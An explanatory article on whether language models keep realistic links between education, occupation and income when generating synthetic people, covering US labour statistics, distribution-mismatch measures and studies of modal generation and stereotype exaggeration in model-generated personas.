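# Do language models keep the real links between education, occupation and income when they generate people?

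## What ties education, occupation and income together, and how does a model generate a person?

Social scientists most often describe a person's place in society by education, occupation and income. The three are linked because schooling qualifies people for some jobs, and jobs differ in pay. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can invent people who have all three, along with a name, an age and a life story. Companies and researchers test products and survey questions on these invented people because using real people is slower and more expensive. Other users want characters for fiction, or artificial records to use in place of confidential ones.

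For most of these uses, the schooling, jobs and pay of the invented people should be related roughly as they are in a real population. In the United States, which has unusually detailed official statistics, the three are related, but only loosely.

### The pattern in US data

Pay rises with education. The table shows weekly earnings of full-time employees aged 25 and over in the third quarter of 2026, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026).

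| Highest education | A tenth earn less than | A quarter earn less than | Median | A quarter earn more than | A tenth earn more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | $512 | $655 | $819 | $1,089 | $1,457 |
| High school diploma | $585 | $747 | $993 | $1,402 | $1,941 |
| Some college or associate degree | $653 | $848 | $1,140 | $1,607 | $2,293 |
| Bachelor's degree | $797 | $1,091 | $1,602 | $2,396 | $3,645 |
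| Advanced degree | $981 | $1,369 | $1,932 | $2,913 | $4,249 |

Median earnings rise steadily with education, but the ranges overlap a great deal. About one in ten workers with only a high school diploma earns more than the median worker with an advanced degree. A quarter of workers with a bachelor's degree earn less than $1,091, which is below the median for people who left college without a degree or earned an associate degree. Earnings also vary with other attributes, such as sex. A quarter of men with only a high school diploma earn more than $1,549, which is above the $1,434 median for women with a bachelor's degree.

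The tie between education and occupation is similar. In the year to March 2026, 64.5 percent of employed graduates worked in professional, managerial, business or financial occupations, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. Another 8.7 percent had service jobs, such as cooking, cleaning and care work, and 3.1 percent drove vehicles or moved goods. Among people aged 22 to 27 without a four-year degree, 17.2 percent worked in the professional and managerial groups.

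Economists call graduates overqualified, or underemployed, when their job does not typically require a degree. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks this for graduates aged 22 to 27, using a Department of Labor questionnaire about the education each job requires. It found that 41.5 percent of them were underemployed in the first quarter of 2026. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that the figure had risen to 42.5 percent by November. Service, manual and transport occupations together account for 19.5 percent of young graduates in the Economic Policy Institute's count, so roughly half or more of the underemployed must work in offices, in sales or in less demanding professional and managerial jobs.

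The education typically required to enter a job is a poor guide to the education of the people who hold it. Waiting tables typically requires no formal education, and most waiters learn the job within a month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Waiters and waitresses*. Yet Data USA's *Waiters & waitresses*, built on census data, lists 45,090 waiters with a business degree in 2024 and another 21,538 who had studied visual or performing arts. The Bureau itself cautions that workers may have more or less schooling than their occupation typically requires.

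Pay also varies widely within an occupation. Electricians need a high school diploma and usually an apprenticeship. Their median annual wage was $63,190 in May 2025, with the bottom tenth earning less than $42,640 and the top tenth more than $108,510, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*. Elementary school teachers usually need a bachelor's degree. Their median was $63,970, with the bottom tenth below $47,960 and the top tenth above $104,340, according to the Bureau's *Kindergarten and Elementary School Teachers*. The medians are only $780 apart, so nearly half of electricians earn more than the median teacher. Pay also varies by state, and teachers' average pay ranged from $52,300 in Mississippi to $97,970 in Washington State, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

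These occupational wages come from employers and leave out overtime and the self-employed, while the weekly earnings in the table come from households and include overtime. Electricians often work overtime, so an invented salary for an electrician could look too high against the employer data but not against the household data.

Economists often condense the link between schooling and pay into one formula, the Mincer equation, named after the economist Jacob Mincer:

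log(W) = β₀ + β₁X + β₂X² + β₃S + ε

W is the wage, S is years of schooling and X is years of potential work experience, which researchers usually estimate as age minus schooling minus six. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the wage, each further year of schooling goes with a roughly constant percentage rise in pay. Experience also raises pay, but each further year adds less because β₂ is negative. The last term, ε, covers all other differences in pay between people.

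Bhatt, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *DiffLTM*, fitted this equation to about 100,000 records from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly household survey. The coefficients were 0.127 for schooling, 0.089 for experience and −0.0014 for experience squared. An extra year of schooling went with about 13.6 percent more pay, and pay peaked after about 31 years of experience. Among people who spoke no English, the schooling coefficient was only 0.015, or about 1.5 percent more pay per year of schooling, so the national figure does not apply to every group.

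The equation has no term for occupation, so β₃ includes the wage gains people get when schooling leads them to better-paid work. The coefficients also describe only averages. If a model gave every generated person exactly the wage the equation predicts, the generated data would reproduce the coefficients perfectly, but no electrician would earn more, and no graduate less, than others of the same age and schooling.

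### Marginal, joint and conditional distributions

In a group of 1,000 full-time workers that matches the quarterly earnings figures, 250 earn less than $898 a week, which counts as low pay here, and 480 have at least a bachelor's degree. The official release gives only a few points in each group's earnings distribution, so the four inner numbers below are estimates interpolated between those points.

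| | Under $898 a week | $898 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 58 | 422 | 480 |
| No bachelor's degree | 192 | 328 | 520 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The totals at the edges are marginal distributions, which show how one attribute is spread over the population regardless of the others. Here 48 percent are graduates and 25 percent have low pay. A marginal distribution depends on the population it describes. Among all employed people, including part-timers and the self-employed, 44.5 percent had a bachelor's degree in 2024 (Census Bureau, 2025).

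The four inner cells form the joint distribution, which is how often each combination occurs. For example, low-paid graduates make up 5.8 percent of these workers. A conditional distribution describes one attribute among people who share another. Among graduates, 12 percent have low pay (58 of 480), but among low-paid workers, 23 percent are graduates (58 of 250).

A model can match the real distribution of each attribute and still get their joint distribution wrong. Suppose it generates 1,000 people with the right totals, 480 graduates and 250 low-paid workers, but assigns pay without regard to education. It will produce 120 low-paid graduates, about twice the real number. If it gives low pay only to people without degrees, it will produce no low-paid graduates. Both populations would pass separate checks on education and pay. Tests of generated people therefore need to compare combinations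 of attributes, usually with a measure of association.

### How a language model writes a person

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When a user asks for a working adult with an education, an occupation and an income, the model has no finished person in store to copy out. Suppose the line "Education: bachelor's degree" comes first. Those words are then part of the text from which the model computes the occupation, and both lines are part of the text from which it computes the income:

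P(education, occupation, income) = P(education) × P(occupation | education) × P(income | education, occupation)

The vertical bar means "given". With the US shares above, 44.5 percent of workers are graduates and 8.7 percent of graduates have service jobs, so just under 4 in every 100 generated workers should be graduates in service jobs. If a model gave such jobs to only 1 percent of its graduates, the combination would fall to fewer than 1 in 200 workers, and no later choice of income could correct the shortfall.

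Sampling education and then occupation from a population's probabilities gives the same joint distribution as sampling them in the reverse order. A language model instead computes each probability from the preceding words, with no underlying population to force the two orders to agree. For example, a model might often add "high school diploma" after "waitress" and hardly ever add "waitress" after "degree in business". The people it generates would then differ depending on which field comes first.

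Every probability in the formula also depends on the prompt. A request for "a typical American" and a request for "a customer of a private bank" should lead to different incomes, and smaller differences in wording can have effects the user did not intend. A name on the first line can influence everything below it. If a user asks for fifty people in one reply, the model generates the fiftieth from a text that already contains the other forty-nine. Many current models also write some reasoning before they answer, and a plan in that reasoning, such as "a nurse in her forties from Ohio", settles several attributes before the description begins.

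The generated person also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt yields more or less the same person each time. Only 34.8 percent of US graduates work in their largest occupational group, professional and related work. A generator that always chose this group would pick the most probable answer for each graduate but misplace nearly two thirds of them. Giving almost everyone the most typical value is called modal generation.

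Generated people usually take one of four forms. A persona is a short description, written as prose or as a list of attributes. In a story, the same facts may only be implied, so a researcher has to infer a character's income from details such as the flat or the car. A table row puts each attribute in a fixed column, often with many rows in one reply, which makes comparison with a census easy and fixes the order in which the model generates the attributes. For a survey answer, the user describes a person and asks the model to reply as that person, for instance by choosing an income bracket. This is a form of conditional generation, in which the user supplies some attributes and the model fills in the rest. The user can take the supplied attributes from real statistics, as the makers of some persona collections do with census data.

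Bhatt and colleagues built a different kind of generator, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise in all the columns of a row and refines them together. They trained it on millions of census records. When they fitted the Mincer equation to the workers it generated, the schooling coefficient was 0.122, against 0.127 in the real data. For people without English, it was 0.014 against 0.015. So a generator trained on the records themselves can preserve these links closely, even in a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the records. Language models learn mostly from prose, where people appear because somebody had a reason to write about them.

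### Base models and post-trained models

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, they train it only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably follow instructions. A researcher who wants it to generate people might therefore type the heading and first rows of a table and let the model add more rows. Its probabilities reflect how such a document would tend to continue. If the training text mentions graduate lawyers far more often than graduate waiters, a base model can predict that text very well and still describe the workforce inaccurately.

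In the second stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers to requests, then adjust it further to favour answers that human raters or automatic scoring systems prefer. Nearly every chatbot in public use runs on a post-trained model. A rater who sees one persona can judge whether it is clear, plausible and inoffensive, but cannot tell whether 8.7 percent of the model's graduates would have service jobs. A business graduate who waits tables may even seem like a mistake to the rater. Unless developers add a test for it, ordinary post-training does not directly reward a model for keeping the spread of a real population.

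## How is a mismatch measured, and when is it a stereotype?

To test whether a model keeps the links between education, occupation and income, researchers have it generate hundreds or thousands of people. They then count how often each combination occurs and compare the counts with reference data, such as census, survey or labour statistics.

The table below shows an invented population of 1,000 workers, 400 of them graduates. The reference rows stand for official statistics and the generated rows for a model's output.

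| Invented figures | Professional jobs | Office jobs | Manual jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, reference | 60.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Graduates, generated | 87.7% | 10.1% | 2.2% |
| Others, reference | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Others, generated | 3.2% | 17.2% | 79.6% |

### Measures for categories

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute gaps between two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 2 when they don't overlap. Among graduates, the generated share is 27.7 points too high in professional jobs, 14.9 too low in office jobs and 12.8 too low in manual jobs. These gaps sum to 55.4 points, an L1 distance of about 0.55. Half of that, the total variation distance, is 0.28, which means 28 in every 100 generated graduates would have to change job group to match the reference. For people without a degree, the L1 distance is 0.59.

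Both figures compare conditional distributions. The L1 distance treats all categories as equally far apart. This suits occupations better than income brackets, because putting someone one bracket too high is a smaller mistake than putting them five too high. For ordered categories, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how many people would have to change category to make the distributions match, and how far they would have to move.

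Shannon entropy measures the spread within one group:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each category. Entropy is 0 when everyone has the same job and highest when all jobs are equally common, at 1.58 bits for three categories. The reference graduates have an entropy of 1.35 bits and the generated graduates 0.62. Entropy does not depend on which job is most common, so a model that put 60 percent of graduates in manual jobs and 15 percent in professional jobs would match the reference figure of 1.35.

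*Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used entropy to audit more than 1.5 million personas from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. The models generated workers in 41 US occupations, and the audit compared the workers' gender, race and pay with Bureau of Labor Statistics data. Education was not among the attributes. The audit also recorded the share of personas with the most common value, and a share close to 100 percent is the clearest sign of modal generation.

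Cramér's V measures how closely two attributes go together across a whole table. The calculation starts from the number of people each cell would hold if education made no difference to jobs. The reference population has 360 professionals, so 40 percent of them, or 144, would be graduates. The actual number is 240. The gap is 96, and its square divided by the expected number is 64. Adding up the same calculation for all six cells gives a total called chi-squared (χ²), which is 190.5 here. Then

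V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

where n is the number of people and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. V is 0.44 in the reference population and 0.88 in the generated one.

V has no sign, so it could be just as high in a population where graduates did most of the manual work. It also depends on the share of people in each education group. If 80 percent of the generated people were graduates, but each group had the same mix of jobs as in the reference data, V would fall from 0.44 to 0.37. Small samples also inflate V. If education and job were unrelated, a sample of 50 people would still have about an even chance of giving a V above 0.17 in a table of this shape.

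### Measures for pay

Because pay is a number, researchers can also measure how steeply it rises with schooling. The Mincer equation, fitted to US census records, gave a schooling slope of 0.127. In a generated population with a slope of 0.2, pay would rise too steeply with each year of school.

A slope measures how much one trait changes with another, while a correlation measures how closely people follow that trend. Suppose differences in schooling produce a spread (standard deviation) of 0.3 in the logarithm of pay, and everything else produces a spread of 0.6. The correlation between schooling and log pay is then 0.45. If a model keeps the slope but halves the spread from everything else, the correlation rises to 0.71, and if it removes that spread entirely, the correlation reaches 1. Someone who looked only at correlations might conclude that the model exaggerates the rewards of schooling,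 when it actually understates how much pay varies among people with the same schooling.

To compare pay between occupations, van der Linden and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares their order by generated pay with their order by real pay and equals 1 if the two orders are identical. A model that doubled every real salary would therefore still score 1. The size of the pay gaps between occupations doesn't affect the score either. Swapping electricians and elementary school teachers, whose median pay is almost the same, lowers it as much as swapping two neighbours in the ranking whose pay differs by $40,000.

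### Systematic shift and stereotype exaggeration

A model can under-represent a group by a similar amount everywhere, or it can exaggerate the differences between occupations. To separate the two, van der Linden and colleagues adapted a method from audits of image search. For each occupation they took a group's real share and its generated share, then fitted a curve through the 41 points:

logit(generated share) = α + β × (real share − median real share)

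The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and using it keeps the predicted shares between 0 and 100 percent. The intercept, α, is the logit of the generated share expected in an occupation where the group's real share is at its median. The systematic shift is that expected share minus the real median. For women, the four models together had an α of −0.85, which corresponds to an expected share of 30 percent. The real median was about 36 percent, so the shift was −6.1 points. This shift describes only the middle of the range, and averaged over all 41 occupations, the same personas slightly over-represented women.

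The slope, β, shows whether the model widens or narrows the differences between occupations. The audit compares it with parity, the slope at which those differences keep their real size. A steeper slope indicates stereotype exaggeration, where a group's share is too high in occupations where it is already common and too low where it is rare. A flatter slope normally means that the model evens out the differences, but it can also mean that a group is nearly absent from almost every occupation, as the audit found for Black workers. The slope is therefore hard to interpret without the shift. A few very segregated occupations can also determine the slope, so the audit's main results come from a regression that gives outlying occupations less weight.

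The same split applies to education. In the invented reference population, graduates make up 67 percent of professionals, 36 percent of office workers and 17 percent of manual workers. A purely systematic shift might raise each share by 10 points, to 77, 46 and 27 percent. The generated shares are instead 95, 28 and 2 percent, which widens the gap between professionals and manual workers from 50 points to 93.

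### Correct marginals can hide wrong links

Checking attributes one at a time can favour the wrong method. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of making Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer like members of a particular group. The first described the group in the prompt. The second, OpinionGPT, used a version of the model for each group, trained further on Reddit posts by its members. With each method, the model answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, for ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives.

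The researchers first compared the spread of answers to each question separately. OpinionGPT improved on the unmodified model more than prompting did for eight of the ten groups. To compare the links between questions, they then calculated each group's average answer to every question that had a meaningful average, and correlated each pair of questions across the ten groups. They did this for the survey and for each method. The middle column below shows whether the same pairs of questions are correlated in the survey and in each method's answers, and the right-hand column shows the typical error in the correlations.

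| Compared with the full survey | Agreement in pattern (1 is perfect) | Typical error (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Group described in the prompt | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Shuffled survey averages | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Random halves of the survey | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Neither method came close to the real structure. Prompting reproduced the pattern somewhat better, but its correlations were slightly further off in size. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 topics, prompting did better on both pattern and size.

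The last two rows are baselines. For the shuffled data, the researchers rearranged the group averages separately for each question, which keeps each question's set of averages but destroys the links between questions. The other baseline compares random halves of the survey and shows the best result anyone could expect. The scores cover attitudes, one small model and averages for ten groups, so they don't apply to jobs and pay, but the same baselines can be used there. A researcher can shuffle the occupation column of a census sample and compare it with the original. If a generated population comes no closer to the real link than the shuffled sample does, it has lost that link, even if its totals are accurate.

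Similarity scores are hard to interpret without such a baseline. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) built synthetic versions of Adult, a standard dataset of 45,222 people from the US census. One version treated all the attributes as independent, which removed every link between them, but it still scored 0.895 out of 1 on a measure that compares the table for each pair of attributes with the real one. The invented population shows how this can happen. When similarity is calculated as 1 minus the total variation distance for the whole table, a shuffled version of the reference population, which has no link, scores 0.81, while the generated version, whose link is too strong, scores only 0.71.

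Recent models can also match single attributes closely but get the links between them wrong. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data* (Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues, 2026) compares generated patients with a sample of 1,000 Japanese hospital records of hip fractures. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash summary figures for 12 attributes, such as averages and category shares, and asked each model for 1,000 patients with plausible relationships between the attributes. Gemini matched the averages almost exactly, and Claude was nearly as close.

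| Rank correlation | Real records | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Days until rehabilitation and days until surgery | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Ability on admission and on discharge | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The patients Claude generated had almost no link between rehabilitation and length of stay, and far too strong a link between the two waiting times. An average over many links can hide such opposite errors. Each model produced only one dataset, so another attempt might have different errors. Models also have difficulty with combinations when they answer questions. In *Beyond Facts* (2026), they generally answered questions about marginal distributions better than questions about conditional or joint ones, even though the prompt contained the text they needed.

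### The economists' account of stereotypes

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, distinguish three ways social scientists have used the word "stereotype". Many economists have treated stereotypes as reasonable guesses about a person based on accurate knowledge of the group. A sociological tradition treats them as false and derogatory generalisations that come from prejudice. In social psychology, they are simplified pictures of real differences between groups, useful but often exaggerated. The paper turns this third idea into a formula.

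The formula starts from how typical an attribute is of a group, which the paper measures by a ratio:

R = share with the attribute in the group / share with it in the comparison group

People then overestimate attributes with a high ratio, because these come to mind first. In one version of the model, the share that people believe in is

believed share = real share × R^θ / (sum of real share × R^θ over all attributes)

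The exponent θ sets how strongly beliefs are distorted. When θ is 0, beliefs are accurate, and when it is 1, each share is multiplied by the full ratio. Dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to 100 percent again.

The generated rows in the invented population come from this formula with θ = 1. For graduates, the calculation is:

| Graduates (invented) | Professional jobs | Office jobs | Manual jobs |
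|---|---|---|---|
| Real share | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Ratio to the share among others | 3.00 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Real share × ratio | 180.0 | 20.8 | 4.5 |
| Rescaled to 100 | 88 | 10 | 2 |

For people without a degree the ratios are reversed, and the result is about 3, 17 and 80 percent. Every difference still has the right direction, with graduates more likely to be professionals and less likely to do manual work. But graduates in manual jobs have fallen from 60 to about 9 per 1,000 workers, and professionals without a degree from 120 to 19. The odds of having a degree are 10 times as high for a professional as for a manual worker in the reference population, and 1,000 times as high in the generated population. A weaker distortion, with θ = 0.5, would leave 6 percent of graduates in manual jobs.

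Psychologists say that a stereotype of this sort has a "kernel of truth" because it exaggerates a real difference. It can still be a very poor guide to individuals. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of Florida, which people associate with the elderly only because old people are somewhat more common there than elsewhere. In the 2010 census, only about 17 percent of Florida's residents were over 65, and the largest age group was 19 to 44, as in the rest of the country.

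The example also shows how stereotypes differ from modal generation, which would make nearly every generated Floridian 19 to 44 years old. In the invented population the two are hard to tell apart, because professional work is both the most common job for graduates and the job that most distinguishes them from non-graduates. A better test uses groups with the same most common job. Suppose that half of graduates and half of non-graduates have office jobs, 35 percent of graduates and 10 percent of non-graduates are professionals, and the rest of both groups do manual work. Modal generation would give nearly all graduates office jobs, while the stereotype formula with θ = 1 would make 69 percent of them professionals.

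The result also depends on the comparison group. Graduates may seem typically professional compared with people who left school at 18, but less so compared with people with doctorates. In a laboratory experiment, Bordalo and colleagues showed participants a group of everyday objects next to a comparison group. Changing only the comparison group changed participants' estimates for the original group. Anyone claiming that a model stereotypes graduates therefore has to name the comparison group.

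Human beliefs do not always fit the formula. In the research the paper reviews, many studies found that people's beliefs about race and gender were roughly accurate, while others found that people exaggerated or underestimated the differences. The evidence for exaggeration was stronger for age and politics. The theory also concerns human memory, so the formula can describe a pattern in a model's output without explaining how the model produced it.

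Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, applied a related formula to political parties. They asked six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, to place Republicans and Democrats on the scales of the American National Election Studies, a long-running US voter survey. They compared the answers with the positions that party supporters had given for themselves:

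predicted average = (1 + γ) × real average of the group − γ × real average of the other group

If Republicans average 5 on a scale and Democrats 3, a γ of 0.5 would put Republicans at 6. Across ten questions, survey respondents who guessed the parties' positions exaggerated the differences, with an average γ of 0.44. The models exaggerated them more, with averages from 0.59 to 1.66. The amount varied widely from question to question, and one model had a negative γ on a second questionnaire, about moral values. These are older models and the subject is politics, but the same calculation would work for the average incomes of graduates and non-graduates.

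Getting the direction right is therefore weak evidence that a generated population is realistic. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers validate simulated participants, and matching the direction of an effect is one of the common tests. In the largest example, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects in 156 published studies. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model, and they overestimated the size of effects.

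### Which mismatches are stereotypes?

Generated people can differ from real ones in four main ways, and a single population can show several of them.

| Mismatch | Example | How to detect it | Is it stereotyping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong marginals | 80 percent of workers are graduates, but each group has the right jobs | Compare the totals | No |
| Links too weak | Graduates and others have the same mix of jobs | V or slope below the reference | No |
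| Links too strong | Graduates in manual jobs almost vanish | V or slope above the reference | Yes, if a real difference has grown |
| Too little spread | Nearly everyone with the same education has the same job | Entropy or variance within each group | Only if it enlarges a difference between groups |

Wrong marginals can do harm even when there is no stereotype. A company that tests a product on personas who are nearly all graduates will learn little about its other customers, even if the graduates are realistic. Links that are too weak can also hide inequality, for example by giving people without degrees the same pay as graduates.

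A link can also be strong but point the wrong way. If a model gave most manual jobs to graduates, V might be high, but the model would not be exaggerating a real difference. Jeoung and colleagues note that some stereotypes have no factual basis and come from propaganda or misinformation. A false link like this may well be a stereotype in the everyday sense, but it is not stereotype exaggeration. To show that it reflects a common prejudice, a researcher would need other evidence, such as surveys of what people believe.

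Too little spread is the hardest mismatch to classify. If a model gives everyone an office job, all differences between groups disappear and there is no stereotype. If it makes all graduates professionals and everyone else a manual worker, it exaggerates a real difference as much as possible, and V is 1. For pay, the answer depends on the measure. Suppose a model gives every worker with a bachelor's degree the real median of $1,602 a week and every worker with only a high school diploma the real median of $993. Comparing the medians would show no exaggeration. But nobody with only a diploma earns more than $1,402, although a quarter of them do in reality, and no graduate earns less than $1,091. Counting the people in each group who earn above or below almost any amount between the two medians would therefore show a large exaggeration.

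### Limits of the reference data

All these comparisons treat the reference data as correct and complete, but the rarest combinations, which matter most for detecting stereotypes, are often missing from official tables. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish earnings for a group with fewer than an estimated 50,000 full-time workers in an occupation. Van der Linden and colleagues could therefore compare men's and women's pay in only 25 of their 41 occupations. That number fell to between 11 and 24 per model because the models often made everyone in an occupation the same gender.

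Published tables also seldom combine all three attributes. A researcher may find one table of education by occupation and another of occupation by income, and have to join them. Ramineni and colleagues point out that such a join has no unique answer without further assumptions. The simplest assumption is that, within an occupation, education and income are unrelated:

P(education, occupation, income) = P(occupation) × P(education | occupation) × P(income | occupation)

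In tests of this approach on the Adult data, with family relationship as the shared attribute, the joined data scored 0.983 for the similarity of two-way tables, against 0.895 when all attributes were treated as independent. For schooling and pay, however, the assumption removes part of the link being measured. If graduate waiters earn more than other waiters, the joined table will not show it, and a model that got the difference right would appear to be wrong. Individual survey records avoid this problem when they include all three attributes, as those in the American Community Survey do.

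The choice of categories also affects the measured mismatch. With only three job groups, a surgeon and a social worker can count as the same, and a model that gave every professional the same job could still match the table. With hundreds of occupations, many cells would be nearly empty, and small samples would produce large differences by chance. Models also generate job titles as free text, so someone has to decide whether a "consultant" belongs in management, finance or computing. The tables that van der Linden and colleagues used had only broad groups for race and gender, and no figures for combinations such as Black women.

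The country and year have to match as well. That audit asked for workers "in the United States" and compared them with 2023 averages, but gave the models no year. A salary a few percent above the 2023 figure might be right for 2025. If a prompt names no country, it is unclear which statistics to compare against. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, tested 15 models against seven sources. Most of the sources are American, but they include Understanding Society from the United Kingdom and the China Family Panel Studies, which makes it easier to recognise a mismatch that appears in only one country's data.

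## Do generated populations keep the pattern of schooling, jobs and income?

In tests so far, generated populations mostly get the direction of the links between schooling, jobs and income right. But they contain far too many people in high-status jobs, and each attribute often predicts the others better than it does in real populations. Few studies test all three together. Some studies count occupations, others look at education or income, and the broadest one compares many survey variables at once.

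### The jobs of generated people

In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek invent participants for simulated chatroom conversations, each with a social role such as software engineer or school teacher. They collected 5,300 roles from Llama 3.1 and 1,100 from each of the other models. They used another language model to sort the roles into the major groups of ISCO-08, the International Labour Organization's standard classification of occupations, and checked the sorting by hand. They then compared each group's share of the roles with the organisation's estimate of its share of world employment in 2023.

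| Occupational group | Share of world employment | Share of generated roles |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, forestry, fishing and elementary work | 40.2% | 0.7% (DeepSeek Chat) to 6.4% (InstructGPT) |
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6% (DeepSeek Reasoner) to 62.2% (Llama 4) |
| Managers | 3.5% | Up to 13.5% (Llama 4) |
| Clerical support workers | 4.9% | 15.4% in Llama 3.3 |

Farming and elementary work (simple, mostly manual jobs such as cleaning and labouring) employ two in five of the world's workers. At that rate, about 440 of 1,100 generated people would have these jobs, but DeepSeek Chat produced about 8. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, came closest, with less than a sixth of the real share.

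Professionals and managers make up 75.7 percent of Llama 4's roles but 13.9 percent of the world's workers. Because of this difference, the total variation distance, which is the share of people who would have to change group to match the reference, is at least 0.62 for Llama 4. The same category makes the distance at least 0.34 for every model.

World employment is a strict test, because farming employs a large part of the workforce in poor countries and very little of it in rich ones. A model that generated only Americans could accurately include few farmers, but it should still include plenty of cleaners, kitchen helpers and labourers, who belong to the same combined category. Llama 4's figure would be high even for a population of only American graduates. The Economic Policy Institute reports that 64.5 percent of employed graduates have professional, managerial, business or financial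 jobs, though the American categories differ somewhat from the international ones.

The task may also have affected the result, because the models were inventing people to hold a conversation. A request for a representative sample of workers might have produced more manual jobs. The comparison covers only occupation, so it shows that the marginal distribution is wrong, not that the models exaggerate stereotypes. That error does make the links harder to test, because 8 people are too few to show whether a model gives farm and elementary workers the right schooling or pay.

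### Schooling and income on their own

Generated people also tend to have too much schooling. In *Exploring the occupational biases and stereotypes of Chinese large language models*, all the models, including ChatGLM, Tongyi Qianwen and Baichuan, tended to generate people with at least a bachelor's degree. ChatGLM produced the largest share of doctorates. Baichuan spread its people more evenly over bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees, which is not much more realistic, since doctorates are much rarer than bachelor's degrees. The link between education and occupation may still be right despite the surplus of graduates, because a model that generates mostly professionals should give most of them degrees.

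Two studies from 2024 compared older models with US census data. In *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, then used in ChatGPT, to pick people at random from the 2020 US population. For each person, the model gave a gender, age, race, level of education, household income and urban or rural home. Before drawing 30 samples of 200 people, the researchers tried several prompts and settings and kept those that came closest to the real figures, so the results show the model at its best. At lower temperatures, some of the smallest racial groups disappeared.

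| Highest education | One sample of 200 | US reference data |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | 23.5% | 38.9% |
| Some college or associate degree | 43.0% | 30.7% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 33.5% | 30.4% |

Most of the people missing at the bottom appear in the middle row instead. The sample contained nobody who had started high school but not finished it, a group that makes up 5.8 percent of the reference population.

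Incomes also bunched in the middle. GPT-3.5 generated too few households with incomes below $15,000 a year or of $200,000 or more, and too many with incomes between $25,000 and $100,000. The paper's reference shares for income add up to only 78.5 percent, so the direction of these gaps is more reliable than their size.

The model could state the real shares when asked. Zhou and colleagues asked it ten times for the Black share of the population, and its answers were always between 12.1 and 12.4 percent. In the sample above, however, 21 percent of the people were Black. Sampling differs from stating a percentage because many separate choices have to add up to the right share.

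The study compared education with gender and race but not with income, and occupation was not among the six traits. Among the generated men, 38.1 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 29.3 percent of real men. For women, the shares were 36 and 31.4 percent. So women were slightly more likely than men to have a bachelor's degree in the real population but slightly less likely in the generated one, though a gap of two points could be chance.

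Of the white people generated, 52.3 percent were graduates, well above the real share. The real shares for Asian, Black and Hispanic people fell within the study's margins of error, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because each sample contained only about 28 Asian people. In a group that small, a graduate share of around 50 percent would vary by about 18 points either way from sample to sample.

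The second study, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, found nearly the opposite problem. It put 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, including some about education, employment and income, to 43 models. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter, rather than having the models generate people. They compared these probabilities with the answers of about 3.2 million people in the 2019 survey.

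All the models showed a marked bias in how often they chose the answer labelled A. To remove such effects, the researchers rearranged the answers many times and averaged the results. Every answer then had a close to equal share. On average, the models' answers were no closer to the census figures than to equal shares.

Real answers split much more evenly on some questions than on others. About half of Americans are women, but only a small minority gave birth in the past year. The models spread their answers about equally widely on both questions. Post-training did not generally fix this, although it tended to bring the answers of models with more than 70 billion parameters closer to the census.

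Both studies tested GPT-3.5, so the format of the request probably explains some of the difference. The people GPT-3.5 generated clustered in the middle of the range, whereas the models that answered separate questions gave almost every option a similar probability. Answers to separate questions also don't describe the same person, so combining the schooling and income answers at random would produce a population with no link between the two.

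Some later models fit single distributions better. *A large language model framework for sample-free population synthesis* had nine models each generate 800 households from the same prompt and scored them by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.224, GPT-4o 0.049 and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, 0.008. DeepSeek R1 took 772 minutes, compared with 19 for GPT-4o.

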